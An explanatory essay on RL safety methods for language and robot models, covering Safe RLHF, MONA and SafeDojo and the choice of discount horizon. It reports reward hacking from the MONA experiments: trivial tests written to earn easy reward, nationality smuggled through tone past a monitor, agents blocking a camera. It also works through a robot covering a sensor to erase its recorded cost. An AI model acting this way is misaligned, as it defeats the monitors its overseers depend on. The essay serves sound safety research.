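Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score well on it. A single preference mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and the two conflict when someone asks for help with a crime. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated them as follows:

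1. Annotators label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then rank answers to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model learns the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, with positive scores for harmful answers and negative scores for harmless ones.
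3. Each model scores the finished answer. PPO then estimates separately how each token changed the expected reward and the expected cost.
4. A Lagrange multiplier combines the two estimates, with a limit on the average cost.

Safe RLHF uses separate task and safety signals, each with its own value estimate, but it defines both returns with the same $\gamma$, so their horizons are not separated. The paper doesn't report the value of this $\gamma$; the $\gamma$ among its training settings is the weight of a different loss. The maximum length was 512 tokens.

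Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, collecting new preference data in each. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo scores, computed from human judges' pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

Two comparisons help explain Safe RLHF's improvement. In the first, training on a single combined preference made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less. Annotators also agreed less often on the combined preference (61.65%) than on helpfulness (69.00%) or safety (66.53%) separately. The second comparison replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight, and none of the seven weights tested, from 0.01 to 100, matched Safe RLHF's balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. These results are good evidence for using separate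 signals and an adjustable multiplier, but no comparison varied a discount factor.

Because the limit applies to the average, very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. In the second and third rounds, the average had to be at most −3. Nine answers at −4 and one harmful answer at +6 would meet that limit exactly.

### What followed Safe RLHF

Much of the later work changes the guarantee or the multiplier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and adds constraints that should hold with high confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps separate reward and cost scores at the last token but replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty, which applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate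 Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps multipliers and scores each answer as a whole, so its objective has no discount. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released.

Other methods use the two predictions while the model generates text. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) trains a critic on complete sampled answers, with one output for quality and another for safety. The method scores a candidate continuation by its task cost if the safety condition holds and gives it a large penalty otherwise. Because the two outputs have separate training signals, a designer can change the penalty without retraining the critic. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trains separate value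 functions for reward and cost, each predicting values for every possible next token at once.

### Conversations and tool calls

Dai and colleagues considered only single-turn conversations and left longer ones to future work. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses longer conversations by treating interaction with people as an infinite-horizon, discounted constrained decision process, since a conversation may have no fixed end. Its two algorithms need no reward model, accept training runs of different lengths and provably converge to a global optimum, but the proofs don't establish which horizon is suitable for harm.

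*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that runs during training, not only the final one, to satisfy the harmlessness limits. Its algorithm collects human feedback by trying slightly altered policies, which may be harmful even if the final policy is safe. The paper proves that the algorithm meets this requirement with high probability.

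If the task has a fixed length, a designer can drop the discount. In *e-COP*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024) limit the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode. They argue that algorithms for infinite-horizon discounted problems can favour short-term constraint satisfaction over the goals of the whole episode. Their optimal policy depends on the step number, as it does when the task and safety discounts differ. They suggest using the method for language models, but they experiment on simulated robots.

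Another way to deal with delay is to move the safety signal closer to the action. *SafeSearch* (2025) trains language models that send search queries before they answer. Searching made answers more helpful but raised the risk when the queries were unsafe. The model didn't learn to write safe queries from a score on the final answer alone, so the method also scores each query at the token where it ends, then adds up the scores without discounting. This works only if an evaluator can recognise the danger in the query itself.

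*TAP* gives each episode of tool use a single score that combines task credit with penalties for harm and for each call. On one of its benchmarks, the median harm penalty is 0.70 and the median call penalty is 0.05, so at those values complete harm lowers the score as much as 14 calls. A catastrophe overrides everything else in the score and has the same effect whenever it happens, but the agent has no separate safety signal on which a designer could set a limit.

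### MONA: a short horizon with an overseer's foresight

A longer horizon also gives an agent more opportunities for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, focus on hacks that need several steps, where an early action makes a later one pay. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent maximises only

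$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count, which is equivalent to setting the discount to 0. The agent can still learn a long plan, as long as each step looks useful to the overseer.

The paper compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credited early actions with later rewards.

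In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the reward for passing them easy to earn. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a hidden set of good tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The experimenters ran each method with ten random seeds.

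In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, the right decision matched nationality every time but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training almost eliminated these penalties, yet the model still scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the experimenters swapped nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

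The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earns 1 for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera can push in both boxes, which increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The one-step agent with good approval pushed in one box and stopped. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the experimenters added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without camera blocking.

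The overseer has to base its approval on its own prediction, not on observed results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried an approval score that depended on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made. The agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy, and the hack returned.

### What MONA costs and leaves open

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, because it rules out excellent plans that the overseer can't understand along with harmful ones. Their example of an excellent plan is AlphaGo's Move 37, which baffled expert Go players before they recognised it as brilliant. In theory the loss can be small. If the approval equals the value function of an expert's policy, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert, and if that policy is optimal, so is the agent's. But obtaining such an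 approval score may be as hard as solving the task. In January 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns their stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection to short-sighted training, that a model may learn to plan ahead internally anyway. They accept that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

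A fourth experiment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The experimenters expected ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents tried colluding, for example by encoding their spending limits in their opening bids, but didn't settle into it under either method. The code for the grid experiment is public, but the language-model training relied on proprietary details, which makes those results harder to replicate exactly.

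A designer can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode by counting the next $M$ rewards and ignoring everything later. A low discount factor, by contrast, still gives later rewards some weight. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that is 50 steps away is worth about 5, enough to justify a hack. But a longer cutoff doesn't always bring a higher return. In the paper's counterexample, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

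### Why a longer safety horizon does a different job

A long-horizon safety critic learns from recorded harm, so it can discover delayed dangers that no overseer foresaw. MONA would miss these unless the overseer predicted them. But a long safety horizon also makes it more attractive to corrupt the record. Suppose a robot incurs a recorded cost of 0.01 at every step, and can instead pay 0.05 once to cover the sensor and incur no recorded cost afterwards:

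| Safety discount | Keep the sensor working | Cover the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

At a discount of 0.99, covering the sensor cuts the discounted cost by 95%. A MONA agent would get no credit for that future reduction unless the overseer approved of covering the sensor. A longer safety horizon therefore helps when the cost signal is reliable but the harm comes late, while MONA helps when the agent could interfere with the signal. Using a learned safety critic as the approval score could restore the incentive to cover the sensor, as the experiment with the frozen model suggests.

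### SafeDojo: counting the riskiest steps

Vision-language-action models are robot models that act from camera images and written instructions. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains one to handle objects without touching obstacles. The policy practises inside a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would show after each group of eight actions. One network scores each predicted frame for task success. Another predicts the probability of contact at each step from the video model's current internal state and the proposed actions.

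The task score is the average over all steps. The safety cost is the average contact probability over the 16 riskiest steps:

$$c = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{16 riskiest}} p_t$$

This replaces the discounted sum in the paper's formal problem definition, which uses one $\gamma$ for both reward and cost. The method compares 16 imagined runs from the same starting point, normalises their task scores and costs separately, and combines them with a Lagrange multiplier. It has no value critic, so neither objective needs a discount in training.

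A predicted contact thus has the same weight at step 5 as at step 200, whereas a discount factor of 0.99 would reduce its weight at step 200 to 13%. But the measure allows brief contact, since a run with three steps of certain contact and no other risk has a cost of 0.19, within the budget of 0.2. It also assigns the same cost to 16 steps of certain contact as to 100.

The next table compares SafeDojo with its starting model (OpenVLA-OFT) and three other methods. SafeVLA also trains under a safety constraint but doesn't use a video model. WMPO and WoVR train in a video model without a safety constraint. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that completed the task, then the percentage that completed it without contact. Training used only the nearby obstacles.

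| Method | Obstacles near the target | Obstacles along the path | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 52.1, 39.0 | 52.1, 43.4 | 20, 10 |
| SafeVLA | 54.3, 45.0 | 56.5, 49.5 | 40, 36 |
| WMPO | 60.6, 44.9 | 55.8, 46.1 | 52, 18 |
| WoVR | 50.6, 37.6 | 50.1, 44.0 | 66, 22 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5, 53.3 | 57.0, 49.6 | 76, 70 |

SafeDojo clearly did best with the obstacle layout it had trained on, but its lead over SafeVLA almost disappeared with a new layout. On real robots, SafeDojo had 35 safe successes in 50 trials and SafeVLA had 18, though ten trials per task is a small sample. About 17% of SafeDojo's successful simulated runs with nearby obstacles still involved contact.

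Removing the safety network lowered safe success on one task from 48% to 38%, which supports predicting safety separately. The multiplier's starting value had a larger effect, because training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates and the multiplier had little time to adjust. Safe success was 38% when it started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. These experiments didn't compare the 16-step average with a discounted sum, so they don't show how much that choice contributed.

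### Has anyone trained a large model with two discounts?

No published work appears to train a large language model or robot model with a safety critic whose discount factor differs from the task's. The driving model in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* had separate value outputs but a single discount factor.

The closest case is *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), which trains a guardrail to steer language-model agents away from danger instead of simply refusing. It learns a discounted worst-case safety value, as Fisac and colleagues did for robots. The guardrail is trained only for safety. When the agent runs, the method combines the safety values with an existing model's scores for the next token. The safety value therefore has its own discount factor, but the method has no task critic with a different one.

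Small agents have used different discount factors for task reward and safety cost, as in the Seaquest experiment. Goodall and Belardinelli also list task discounts of 0.95 and 0.99 and cost discounts of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 for their small tabular problems. No one has tested whether the benefits and problems of separate horizons in small agents carry over to large models.
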